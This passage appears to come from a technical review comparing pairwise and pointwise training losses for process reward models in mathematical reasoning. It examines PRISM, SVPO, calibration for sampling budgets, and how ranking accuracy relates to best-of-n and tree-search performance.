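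The theorem assumes a verifier that only accepts or rejects. A PRM gives graded scores, and ordinary best-of-n picks the solution with the highest score. With many samples, accuracy depends on which solutions get the very highest scores, and a false-positive rate at one cut-off gives little information about that.

### The step-contrastive loss

PRISM's step-contrastive loss is the plain Bradley-Terry loss for two steps with the same prefix. Agrawal and colleagues motivate it with a formula from reinforcement learning in which only the gap between two scores affects how strongly training favours one step over the other. They give two examples of how this differs from cross-entropy, which work out as follows:

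| Case | Correct step | Wrong step | Cross-entropy | Step-contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.77 | 0.67 |
| Wrong order | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.51 | 0.72 |

Cross-entropy penalizes the correctly ordered pair more than the misranked one, mostly because its wrong step scores 0.80, far from the target of 0. This is backwards if the aim is to pick the better step. The step-contrastive loss penalizes the misranked pair more, but only slightly. With scores between 0 and 1, its gradient weights stay between 0.27 and 0.73, so misranked pairs get little extra emphasis.

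Agrawal and colleagues count the first row as mostly a success because the correct step scores higher, but a wrong step with a score of 0.80 is a false positive at any ordinary cut-off. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it doesn't determine where they fall relative to the cut-off. PRISM has a usable scale largely because it starts from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had already learned one through pointwise training.

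Their proof that pairwise training reduces false positives doesn't resolve this. It assumes that, compared with cross-entropy, pairwise training raises the scores of correct steps and lowers the scores of wrong ones by the same amount, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. But PRISM rejects more correct steps than the model it started from, which is hard to reconcile with a general rise in their scores.

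### Hard negatives and the curriculum

The annotated steps in PRM800K yield only about 26,000 pairs with a shared prefix. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues use *temporal lookahead*, which takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong continuation of an earlier prefix. For example, after step 1 of solution A, the correct continuation is 5x = 2(3x − 7), and the negative could be the final step, x = 14, which is true but has no support in the steps written so far.

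These are *hard negatives*, wrong examples that are easy to mistake for right ones. A random step from another problem would be too easy to reject, and a step written by another model would need checking. Lookahead increases the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

However, some of the new labels are doubtful. Lookahead could also select solution A's third step, 5x = 6x − 14, as a negative after step 1. Many people would expand the bracket in their heads and write that line directly, so labelling it wrong penalises a legitimate shortcut.

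Agrawal and colleagues then order the pairs by difficulty, measured as the model's score for the positive step minus its score for the negative. Training starts with gaps of 0.5 to 1 and moves to smaller ones, down to 0.1. They discard pairs with a negative gap, which the model ranks wrongly, because they consider them too difficult to learn from reliably. The final training sets contain 12,000 pairs without lookahead and 132,000 with it.

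The filter probably removes many bad labels, since a good PRM would score a sensible shortcut highly. It also removes the clearest examples of what PRISM is meant to fix, wrong steps that outscore correct ones. If the score gaps come from the starting model, as the fixed group sizes suggest, every pair left in training is already in the right order. PRISM would then learn mainly by widening those gaps, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that a correct order is enough.

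### How much comes from the loss

In the cleanest test, Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on identical positive and negative steps with each loss. On PRMBench, the false-positive rate fell from 69.34% to 67.26% with the pointwise loss and to 61.75% with the pairwise loss. The 5.5-point difference between the two is the best estimate of the loss's own effect. They don't give false-negative rates for this test, so some of the difference could come from one model being stricter overall.

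A second set of runs adds the other parts of the recipe. PRMScore is a weighted combination of F1 scores for recognising correct and wrong steps, and the other columns are percentages:

| Further training | Pairs | False positives | False negatives | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.34 | 4.27 | 65.5 |
| Pairwise | 12,000 | 61.13 | 7.10 | 67.0 |
| Pairwise, curriculum | 12,000 | 60.58 | 7.20 | 67.3 |
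| Pointwise, lookahead | 132,000 | 67.00 | 6.00 | 65.6 |
| Full PRISM | 132,000 | 47.13 | 12.69 | 68.0 |

Most of the drop in false positives came with the larger data set. Under the pairwise loss with a curriculum, going from 12,000 to 132,000 pairs lowered the rate by another 13.5 points. The same data barely helped the pointwise model, so the extra pairs seem to help only with the pairwise loss. The curriculum made almost no difference on the small set, and its effect on the large set is unknown because no pairwise run used that set without it.

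The pointwise results are also relevant to the class-imbalance explanation. Each pair has one positive and one negative step, so the pointwise model trained on balanced labels, yet its false-positive rate barely changed. Either imbalance is not the main cause of the over-crediting, or the fine-tuning was too light to undo its effect. The second is plausible because a model that has already converged under cross-entropy may not change much with more training on the same loss. Training both versions from a plain language model would show which explanation is right, but Agrawal and colleagues did not do this.

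The full recipe makes the model reject more steps overall. PRMBench has about 13,100 wrong steps and 70,300 correct ones, so PRISM accepts roughly 2,900 fewer wrong steps than the original model and rejects roughly 5,900 more correct ones. That may be a good trade if false positives are especially harmful. The model also gets somewhat better at telling correct steps from wrong ones. When Agrawal and colleagues varied the cut-off, they found a better balance between the two kinds of error for PRISM than for the original model.

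### Which errors PRISM catches

The gains on PRMBench are uneven. After the last curriculum round, the score rose by 11.0 points for circular reasoning, 4.7 for missing prerequisites and 4.4 for redundant steps. It rose by only 2.1 points for statements that contradict known facts and 0.1 for steps that contradict each other, and it fell by 2.9 for false claims made with confidence. The largest gains are for errors in the structure of an argument, which makes sense because lookahead trains the model to reject steps that come at the wrong point in a solution. PRMBench may overstate PRISM's ability somewhat because both draw on PRM800K solutions.

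Results on ProcessBench are less favourable. On its MATH problems, PRISM's accuracy on faulty solutions rose from 67.0% to 72.6%, but its accuracy on error-free ones fell from 91.1% to 82.0%. After the last reported round, its F1 score was 0.6 points higher than the original model's on GSM8K but 0.2 to 1.9 points lower on the other three parts. These results don't support the general claim in the paper's abstract that PRISM improves F1 on both benchmarks.

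A higher PRMScore does not necessarily mean better search results. When Song and colleagues used seven PRMs to choose among eight solutions, PRMScore was almost unrelated to accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.05). The Math-Shepherd model had the lowest PRMScore of the seven, 47.0, but chose slightly better than the Qwen model, which had the highest. Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless cite Song and colleagues for the idea that a gain of one or two points brings substantial benefits downstream.

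### Results in search and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues tested PRISM in search on 100 problems from MATH-500, the 2024 AIME and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. They report gains over the original Qwen PRM of up to 22% in beam search and up to 33% in best-of-n. In best-of-n on the MATH problems, the gain was larger for solutions by Llama-3.2-3B than for solutions by a Qwen model, which suggests that PRISM handles unfamiliar writing better.

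These tests added up the scores of all the solutions with the same answer and chose the answer with the largest total, rather than returning the highest-scoring solution. Absolute scores matter under this rule. Suppose three solutions give the answer 7 and score 0.3 each, while one gives 14 and scores 0.8. The totals are 0.9 and 0.8, so 7 wins. Subtracting 0.1 from every score leaves the order of the solutions unchanged but makes the totals 0.6 and 0.7, so 14 wins. Some of PRISM's gain could therefore come from generally lower scores, which reduce the advantage an answer gets from appearing in many solutions.

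For reinforcement learning, Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. They ran it once with each PRM as the source of reward and measured accuracy in percent:

| Benchmark | Original PRM | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.16 | 42.53 |
| AMC | 3.61 | 9.64 |
| MATH-500 | 14.20 | 15.80 |
| AIME | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Minerva | 6.25 | 5.88 |
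| Olympiad | 5.04 | 4.00 |

The 11-point gain on GSM8K is large. The other changes are small in absolute terms, and the scores on Minerva and Olympiad fell. The MATH-500 gain is eight problems out of 500, which a second training run could easily reverse.

The search and reinforcement-learning tests both compare PRISM with the original PRM, which had no further training. Neither includes a pointwise model fine-tuned on the same pairs, so the results show that the full training method can help, but not how much of the benefit comes from ranking.

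## The case for absolute scores

A pointwise loss trains a model to estimate a quantity that doesn't depend on what else is being scored. If the labels are final-answer checks or success rates, that quantity is the probability that a path ends in a correct answer. A score of 0.8 should then mean the same thing at step 2 of an easy question as at step 9 of a hard one. Pairwise scores may not be comparable in this way, and some uses of a reward model require scores that are.

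Zhang and colleagues tested the property with CRM, which learns from absolute labels how likely a path is to still be sound. They pooled solutions to different questions, sorted them by score, and measured how concentrated the correct ones were near the top. CRM did better than PQM, an ordinary PRM and an ORM, all retrained on the same data. The ordinary PRM is also trained pointwise, so pointwise training can't be the whole reason for CRM's advantage. A model can also do better on the pooled test by giving higher scores to solutions to easy questions, which doesn't help in choosing between two solutions to the same question.

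### Questions that yield no pairs

A pairwise loss needs at least one positive and one negative path for the same question. Suppose a solver gets a question right with probability p, and count every path with a right answer as positive. The chance that n independent paths include both kinds is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

For 1,000 questions with eight paths each, the expected counts are:

| Pass rate | Questions with both kinds | Paths usable in pairs | Paths usable pointwise |
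|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 337 | 2,693 | 8,000 |
| 50% | 992 | 7,938 | 8,000 |
| 95% | 337 | 2,693 | 8,000 |

At pass rates of 5% and 95%, a pairwise loss discards two thirds of the labels. At a 5% pass rate, only one path is right in 83% of the questions that still yield pairs. That path appears in all seven pairs, so any quirk in it affects every comparison for that question. Sampling more paths helps slowly, since it takes 59 paths to have a 95% chance of getting at least one right.

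The lost labels may be less useful than one would expect from their number. When every path for a question is wrong, a model can fit the labels by lowering all its scores for that question, without learning to spot any mistakes. Luo and colleagues discarded the problems that their solver always or never solved, and their pointwise model with soft labels still classified steps better than their pairwise one.

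### Cousin nodes

Training on sibling steps leaves another gap. It never compares *cousin nodes*, which are candidate steps at the same depth that follow different prefixes. Here is a small search tree for the algebra problem, with the scores of an imaginary ranking model and the true success rate of each step:

```
Numerator x, denominator 3x − 7
├── M: 5x = 2(3x − 7)        score  0.6    success 80%
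│   ├── M1: 5x = 6x − 14     score  0.2    success 90%
│   └── M2: 5x = 6x − 7      score −0.5    success 15%
└── P: 5x = 2(3x + 7)        score  0.1    success 10%
    ├── P1: 5x = 6x + 14     score  0.8    success 12%
    └── P2: 5x = 6x + 7      score  0.3    success  4%
```

The M branch has the correct minus sign, and the P branch has a plus sign instead. The model ranks all three pairs of siblings correctly, with score gaps of 0.5 between M and P, 0.7 between M1 and M2, and 0.5 between P1 and P2. A hinge loss with a margin of 0.5 is therefore zero for every pair, so training on these pairs doesn't change the model.

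With these scores, a beam search that keeps one prefix does better than one that keeps two, even though the wider search scores more steps. The narrower search keeps M, then compares M1 with M2 and picks M1. The wider search keeps both M and P, so it ranks all four steps at the next level together. The top two are P1 and P2, so it drops M1, the only step likely to lead to 14.

A squared-error loss would correct this. On rStar-Math's scale from −1 to 1, the targets for P1 and P2 are −0.76 and −0.92. Their squared errors, 2.43 and 1.49, are the largest in the tree.

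The problem comes more from the choice of pairs than from the pairwise loss. Subtracting 0.9 from the scores of P1 and P2 would fix the search but leave every gap between siblings unchanged, so sibling pairs provide no direct information about whether to make that correction. Comparing cousins would provide that information. A real network might also generalize from comparing M with P, and score everything below P lower without further training.

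### Squared error and a margin in one model

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, found much the same pattern in a real search. Their method, SVPO, trains a language model together with a *value head*, one extra layer that scores each step between −1 and 1. The data come from tree searches on 15,000 GSM8K and MATH questions, where a correct final answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1.

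Training has two stages. In the first, the language model learns to imitate good solutions while the value head learns absolute targets:

$$L_1 = L_{\text{imitation}} + \left(V(s) - \hat V(s)\right)^2.$$

V(s) is the head's score for the path up to a given step. The target V̂(s) is that step's Q-value, or the final reward if the step ends the solution.

The second stage uses pairs of sibling steps. Write Δ_V for the head's score for the better step minus its score for the worse one. The language model has an implied preference of its own, Δ_π, which measures how much more this stage has raised the log-probability of the better step than that of the worse one, multiplied by a constant. The loss is

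$$L_2 = -\log\sigma(\Delta_\pi) + \max(0,\ \gamma - \Delta_V) + (\Delta_\pi - \Delta_V)^2.$$

The first term is *direct preference optimization*, a common way to train a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. The second is a hinge loss on the value head, with margin γ. The last term pulls the language model's preference towards the head's and treats Δ_V as a fixed number, so it doesn't change the head's score. Removing the last term lowered accuracy on MATH without search from 59.5% to 58.3%.

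Chen and colleagues then removed either the hinge loss or the first-stage squared error, and ran beam searches that kept one prefix or three. The last two benchmarks in the table are harder sets from outside the training data:

| Training | Prefixes kept | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SVPO | 1 | 85.9 | 64.4 | 54.6 | 36.8 |
| Full SVPO | 3 | 86.5 | 67.2 | 55.3 | 40.8 |
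| No margin loss | 1 | 85.4 | 62.5 | 49.6 | 34.9 |
| No margin loss | 3 | 85.2 | 63.7 | 52.2 | 37.5 |
| No squared error | 1 | 83.8 | 60.5 | 52.2 | 30.8 |
| No squared error | 3 | 82.1 | 56.7 | 45.7 | 28.6 |

The wider search was better on all four benchmarks with full training but worse on all four without the squared error, by 3.8 points on MATH and 6.5 on GaoKao2023. Chen and colleagues call the squared error crucial because it gives the model global information about every node in the tree, and suggest a model trained on the margin loss alone may lose the ability to screen cousins.

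The value head shares its network with the language model, so removing the squared error could also have made the solutions themselves worse. That might explain some of the gap between the first and last rows. It can't explain the drop from one prefix to three, because both searches used the same trained model.

The margin loss helps too. When the search keeps one prefix and so compares only siblings, removing the margin loss lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on MATH and by 5.0 on GaoKao2023, where the drop was larger than from removing the squared error. Accuracy also fell when the margin was 0 or too large. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop at large margins to scores bunching near −1 and 1, where candidates become hard to tell apart.

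The model without squared error was clearly more accurate than the full model at ordering the training pairs of steps, yet it guided the search worse. High accuracy on sibling pairs is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model will guide a wide beam search.

The missing experiment would add cousin pairs to the margin loss to test whether the search needs absolute targets or just a wider set of comparisons. The success of rStar-Math, whose preference model trained mostly on siblings, suggests that absolute targets aren't always necessary. But its search moves down the tree by choosing among siblings, so it relies less on comparisons between cousins. *Direct Value Optimization*, by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, drops preference labels altogether and trains the language model itself with squared error on step values.

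### What a small squared error guarantees

Accurate values also imply accurate preferences. Let g be the true value of an item, r the model's score, and e = r − g the error. The logistic function's slope is never more than ¼, so for any two items

$$\left|\sigma(r_A - r_B) - \sigma(g_A - g_B)\right| \le \tfrac14\,|e_A - e_B|.$$

If the mean squared error is m, the right-hand side averages at most ½√m, even when the two errors have opposite signs and add up. With m = 0.04, the model's preference probabilities are off by at most 0.1 on average. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar bound, also proportional to √m.

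A model can rank reasoning paths correctly without scoring them accurately. If it gets every gap exactly right but scores every path 10 points too high, its preferences are perfect, but every squared error is 100. The search tree is a milder case, where the hinge loss is zero but the squared errors add up to 5.1.

The bound is weaker than it may sound, because it limits the error in a probability, not the number of pairs in the wrong order. If two steps have true values of 0.50 and 0.40, scores of 0.44 and 0.46 have squared errors of only 0.0036 each but put the steps in the wrong order. Many candidate steps in a search have values about this close.

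It also assumes a small squared error without showing how to get one. When questions differ a lot in difficulty, a model can cut its squared error substantially by learning which questions are easy, and still be poor at ranking solutions to any one of them. Learning which questions are easy does not reduce a pairwise loss. Which effect is larger depends on the data, and the error bounds in *Pointwise or Pairwise* contain terms that can favour either learning values or learning their differences.

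The paper with the bound recommends using both losses. It trains one network on chat preferences with a Bradley-Terry loss and on quality ratings with squared error. With Gemma 2B and the larger of two data sets, the preference score's RewardBench average rose from 68.2 to 72.8, and the rating score's rose from 50.6 to 63.6. The joint model saw both data sets, while each baseline saw only one, so part of the gain may come from the additional data.

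### Ratings and preferences for the same replies

Most comparisons of the two losses have this flaw, because ratings and preferences usually come from different data. Wang and colleagues avoided it for chat replies. Their annotators rated each of two replies on a five-point scale and then chose the better one. The team trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of label and tested it on RewardBench:

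| Training | Overall | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Squared error, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |

The best pointwise model and the best purely pairwise one differ by 0.3 points, too little to matter. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of loss is less important than whether training uses everything in the annotations. The plain Bradley-Terry loss ignores how strong each preference is, but it was the best of the four on reasoning. The scaled loss, however, is also pairwise and scored nearly two points lower on reasoning.

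Each kind of label also had information the other lacked. For 22% of the pairs, the annotators' preferences averaged out to zero, and the team dropped those pairs from pairwise training, much as a pairwise loss drops questions where every path is right. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. This may be why training on ratings first and preferences second worked best.

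These are general answers, and rating helpfulness is a looser judgement than deciding whether a solution is correct. In early experiments, the team also made pairs by comparing the ratings of two answers, and the resulting models were weaker than those trained on real preferences. That result may still apply to reasoning, where pairs nearly always come from a similar conversion.

### Scores that set a budget

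The clearest practical use for an absolute score is deciding how much to compute. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, use a PRM to choose how many solutions to sample for each question. If each solution is right with probability p, the number needed to get at least one right solution with probability C is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For C = 99%, that means 2 solutions when p is 0.9, 7 when it is 0.5 and 90 when it is 0.05. The order of the questions isn't enough to work this out. Squaring every success rate would keep the order, but 0.5 would become 0.25 and the budget would go from 7 to 17. Park and colleagues accept that calibration isn't needed for ranking in best-of-n or beam search, where only the order matters.

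The formula needs *calibrated* scores, meaning that paths scored 0.7 succeed about 70% of the time. Existing PRMs often score paths far too high. On AIME problems attempted by a 7B reasoning model, R1-Qwen-7B, the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B differed from the measured success rates by 51 percentage points on average. Park and colleagues reduced the average error to 7 points by replacing the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several percentiles of the success rate, trained on continuations for 500 MATH questions. To set the budget, they used the predicted 10th percentile, a cautious estimate that the true rate should exceed nine times in ten.

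The next table shows accuracy on MATH500 in percent, with at most 64 solutions per question. The last column gives the average share of those 64 that the calibrated version used.

| Solver | One solution | Always 64 | Budget from original PRM | Budget from calibrated PRM | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 62.2 | 36% |
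| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 23% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 31% |

The original PRM's scores were so high that the formula allotted only about one solution per question, which lost nearly all the benefit of best-of-n. The calibrated version kept most of that benefit with much less compute. On AIME, it used more than 90% of the full budget with every solver, so it saved little on hard problems.

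Two details weaken this as evidence for pointwise losses. The calibrated PRM only set the budget, and the original PRM still picked the final solution. The original PRM was also trained on pointwise labels, yet it was badly calibrated. A pointwise loss is meant to produce a meaningful probability, but that probability may not be reliable for new questions or a new solver.

A developer could train a reward model by ranking and then try to calibrate its scores. Standard corrections such as temperature scaling apply one curve to every score. Park and colleagues found that these corrections often failed on AIME because the size of the error varied from case to case. Pairwise scores would probably be harder to correct this way, since the scores for each question can have a different offset. Retraining the output layer, as Park and colleagues did, might also work for a ranking model, but they didn't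 test one.

Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, learn the whole distribution of likely success rates instead of a few percentiles. On AIME, this cut the calibration error by 52% on average, compared with 25% for their version of the percentile method. But for R1-Qwen-7B the error fell from 77 points to 42, still far too large to treat the score as a probability. Ma and colleagues note that their method inherits the ranking quality of the underlying PRM, so calibration can't fix a model that ranks paths badly.

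Scores can also tell a search when to stop. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a PRM called BetaPRM to predict a success rate μ and a concentration κ, which expresses how certain that prediction is. The uncertainty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

For μ = 0.75, the uncertainty is 0.14 when κ is 8 and 0.04 when κ is 99. Sampling stops when the leading solution's score minus its uncertainty is higher than every rival's score plus its uncertainty. If the top two solutions score 0.80 and 0.60, each with an uncertainty of 0.05, sampling stops because 0.75 is higher than 0.65. If both uncertainties are 0.15, sampling continues because 0.65 is lower than 0.75. On mathematics problems with images, this method used up to 34% fewer tokens than always sampling 16 solutions, and accuracy increased.

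This stopping rule depends only on the gap between two scores, so a ranking model with good uncertainty estimates could also use it. The next part of the method does need an absolute scale. When the search continues, it returns to the first step whose cautious score is below a fixed cut-off and samples new continuations from just before that step.

### Noisy values and different solvers

Pointwise training can reduce the problem of noisy targets, which Guan and colleagues give as a reason to use ranking instead. Squared error and cross-entropy are both lowest when the prediction equals the average label, so high and low measurements cancel out over many similar prefixes. With less data the network may fit the noise instead, which Li and colleagues designed BetaPRM partly to prevent. Its loss is the negative log-probability of K successes in N continuations under the predicted distribution,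 so the model can lower its certainty instead of matching K/N exactly. When choosing among 16 solutions, BetaPRM beat a PRM trained with cross-entropy on K/N by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the base model, though some of this gain may come from its selection rule, which also penalises uncertain steps.

Dependence on the solver is a harder objection, because the error doesn't average out. A success rate depends on both the prefix and the model that continues from it, but the PRM usually receives only the prefix. Suppose step M1 leads to the right answer 90% of the time with a strong solver and 40% with a weak one, while M2 does so 15% and 5% of the time. A PRM trained on the strong solver's success rates will overrate M1 by 50 percentage points for the weak solver, but it will still correctly rank M1 above M2 for both. The calibration methods correct the scores by collecting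 new continuations from the solver being used, which takes more compute.

The ranking can also depend on the solver. A strong solver might succeed 95% of the time with a clever substitution and 80% with a routine expansion, while a weak solver might succeed 20% of the time with the substitution and 60% with the expansion. The substitution is better for the strong solver and the expansion for the weak one, so a ranking learned from one would be wrong for the other.

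## Is a correct ordering enough to recover the best path?

Picking one solution out of several seems to require only a ranking, whereas setting a sampling budget requires an absolute score. Chen and colleagues justify SCPRM's pairwise loss by stating that ranking consistency "is sufficient for the optimal path recovery", but they give no proof or conditions. The claim is true when the model ranks every candidate correctly and the system only has to return the top one. In practice, models misrank some candidates, and many systems use the scores for more than picking the final solution.

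### What a correct ordering guarantees

Write r(y) for the true quality of a path y and r̂(y) for the model's score. Suppose the score is a strictly increasing function h of the true quality, so that r̂(y) = h(r(y)). If y* is the best path, then for every other candidate y

$$r(y^*) \ge r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; h(r(y^*)) \ge h(r(y)),$$

so y* also has the highest score. For example, three paths with success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.15 have log-odds of 2.20, 0.41 and −1.73. The first path wins on both scales. The function h can even change from one question to the next, because best-of-n never compares paths for different questions.

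Best-of-n doesn't require a correct full ordering. Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs, but only the 15 pairs that include the best path affect whether it is selected. The other 105 could all be in the wrong order and the best path would still be selected.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) also prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfect ordering is optimal for best-of-n. Their main result is that the same isn't true for reinforcement learning.

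### Order consistency without Bradley-Terry

The fullest version of the argument for ranking comes from Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They call a reward model *order consistent* if, for any two items with different true rewards,

$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0.$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is designed to put paths in the correct order and to meet a harder requirement, that the gap between two paths' scores equal the log-odds of one beating the other. If only the order matters, other losses might work just as well.

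Their alternative labels every winner 1 and every loser 0, trains an ordinary classifier on the separate items instead of on pairs, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward. If the classifier gets both items of a pair right, it also orders them correctly. So if it misclassifies 5% of winners and 5% of losers, it misorders at most 10% of the pairs. Because this loss is pointwise, order consistency is not in itself an argument for pairwise training.

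Sun and colleagues compared the classifiers with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 runs, using chat data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained small models on fixed numerical representations of the text and used an existing reward model in place of human annotators. They measured how much replies improved when they used each new model to pick the best of 500. The classifiers generally did better, and they lost less accuracy as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38%. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

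This conflicts with the Skywork-Reward experiments, where the same kind of classifier scored six points below Bradley-Terry on RewardBench. Those experiments trained all of a 27-billion-parameter model, and their labels may have been cleaner. If label noise explains the conflict, the better loss for reasoning could depend on where the labels come from. Checking final answers gives nearly noise-free labels for the answers, but step labels estimated from a few sampled continuations are noisier.

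Sun and colleagues also paired replies to different prompts, which improved the reward models substantially, especially when replies to the same prompt were similar in quality. Two random replies to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators label the pair correctly more often. For reasoning, pairing a right solution to one question with a wrong solution to another would also train the model to give comparable scores across questions.

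Label errors also limit what we can conclude from a good fit to the labels. If a model agrees with 99.5% of the labels on new pairs, and 97.3% of the labels are right, then at most 3.2% of its orderings can be wrong, which is the sum of the two error rates. Sun and colleagues prove a much looser formal bound, which guarantees only about 70% correct orderings for the same figures.

### Paths that training never compares

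SCPRM's loss ranks positive paths above negative ones but doesn't rank the positive paths against each other. In the glioblastoma example, either of the valid paths, through PTEN or PDCD4, could come first. This is harmless if any valid path will do. If the best path is the shortest one or the one with the strongest evidence, training would also need pairs that compare positive paths with each other.

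Some paths are neither positive nor negative. The path from breast cancer to PTEN to miR-21 contains no error, but it hasn't reached an answer yet. In the earlier example, its reward was −0.51, compared with −0.37 for the complete path. If the model had estimated its closeness to the goal as 0.85 instead of 0.70, its reward would have been −0.32, and a search that ranked unfinished paths alongside finished ones would have put it first. No training pair compares the two, so only the closeness term, which is trained on an absolute target, could keep the unfinished path lower.

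A correct order on the training pairs also may not hold for new paths, and selection makes the remaining errors more harmful. Suppose 1% of a solver's paths are wrong but contain a pattern that the model overrates, so they outscore all other paths. Suppose the model ranks all other pairs correctly. Two random paths include exactly one of these bad paths about 2% of the time, so pairwise accuracy is about 98%. However, 100 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one bad path, which best-of-n will then select.

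Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove a general upper bound on this damage. They measure performance by how often the selected answer beats a random answer from the same solver. The loss from misranking grows at most in proportion to the number of sampled paths, n, times the pairwise error rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. Sampling more paths makes it more likely that at least one is good, but it also raises the bound, so n needs tuning.

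They also propose choosing at random from a top fraction of the samples instead of always taking the highest-ranked one. In the example, choosing from the top 10 of 100 samples would select a bad path only about 10% of the time. But if only two or three of the 100 samples are right, a random choice from the top 10 will usually miss them.

### Pairwise accuracy and selection accuracy

Papers on reward models often report pairwise accuracy, but best-of-n needs one right path to beat every wrong one. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, reports both measures and calls best-of-n accuracy the stricter one because a single ranking error is enough to fail. If the errors are independent, a right path beats 15 wrong ones with probability 0.95¹⁵ = 0.46 when pairwise accuracy is 95%. The table gives the chance for other cases:

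| Accuracy per pair | 3 wrong paths | 15 wrong paths | 63 wrong paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 86% | 46% | 4% |
| 99% | 97% | 86% | 53% |

Real errors are not independent, because the right path has the same score in all 15 comparisons. If that score is unusually low, many of the comparisons fail together. If the scores of right and wrong paths follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for 95% pairwise accuracy, the right path ranks first about 70% of the time.

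Without assumptions about how the errors are distributed, best-of-n could succeed on anywhere from 25% to 95% of questions. It succeeds on 95% if all the errors fall on the same 5% of questions, and on 25% if three quarters of the questions have exactly one error each. Pairwise accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how often best-of-n will succeed.

SCPRM's results suggest that assuming independent errors is too pessimistic. With Llama3.1-8B on ComplexWebQuestions, it ranked 81.9% of test pairs correctly. At that accuracy, if errors were independent and each question had one right path and 15 wrong ones, the right path would come first only 5% of the time. Yet the search's top answer was right for 73.3% of questions. Having several right paths probably helps too, since only one of them has to rank first.

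### Full paths and their prefixes

Even a perfect ordering of complete paths doesn't determine how their prefixes are ordered. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on full texts can give any score to a partial text. It could score every unfinished solution 0 and still rank the finished ones correctly. Best-of-n would then pick the best solution in its sample, but beam search would have no basis for choosing which partial solutions to keep.

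The freedom arises because standard training uses only the model's output at the final token, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out. SCPRM has less freedom because it adds up step risks and has a separate loss at the first faulty step.

An obvious remedy is to let each prefix inherit the preference between the full paths. A counterexample in Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, shows how this can fail. Suppose P and Q are two alternatives for the same next step. The best solution starts with P, and so do two bad ones, while a mediocre solution starts with Q. The training data contain three correct comparisons:

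| Preferred solution | Other solution | Preference passed to the prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Best (P) | Mediocre (Q) | P over Q |
| Mediocre (Q) | First bad one (P) | Q over P |
| Mediocre (Q) | Second bad one (P) | Q over P |

P wins one comparison in three, so the Bradley-Terry loss gives it a score 0.69 below Q's. A search that keeps only one prefix drops P and can no longer reach the best solution.

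Absolute targets can fail in the same way. In a second counterexample from the same paper, P leads to a solution worth 6 or one worth −6 with equal probability, while Q always leads to a solution worth 4. P averages 0 and Q averages 4, so a model trained on those averages also prefers Q.

Rashid and colleagues conclude that a prefix should get the score of its best possible continuation. This rule would work poorly for mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, because a later step can nearly always repair a mistake. Solution B's faulty third step would score as high as solution A's correct one. When the solver can only try a few continuations, their average score is more useful, even though it sometimes leads the search away from the best path.

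### Why tree search depends on scale

Beam search needs only an ordering, though it must cover all the prefixes that compete at once, including cousin nodes. Monte Carlo tree search needs more, because it adds an exploration bonus, the square-root term in the UCT formula, to each step's average value. Suppose the search has visited two sibling steps 20 times in total and the bonus has a weight c of 1:

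| Step | Visits | Value | Bonus | Total | Total with values × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 16 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 1.03 | 6.43 |
| P | 4 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 1.17 | 3.87 |

With the original values, the search visits P next because it has explored P less. Multiplying the values by ten keeps M ahead of P but makes the bonus almost irrelevant, so the search visits M again. If the values stayed the same, the search would not return to P until the parent had more than 10¹⁵ visits. If M's early lead came from a few lucky continuations, the search would in practice never correct for it. Multiplying c by ten as well would restore the original behaviour.

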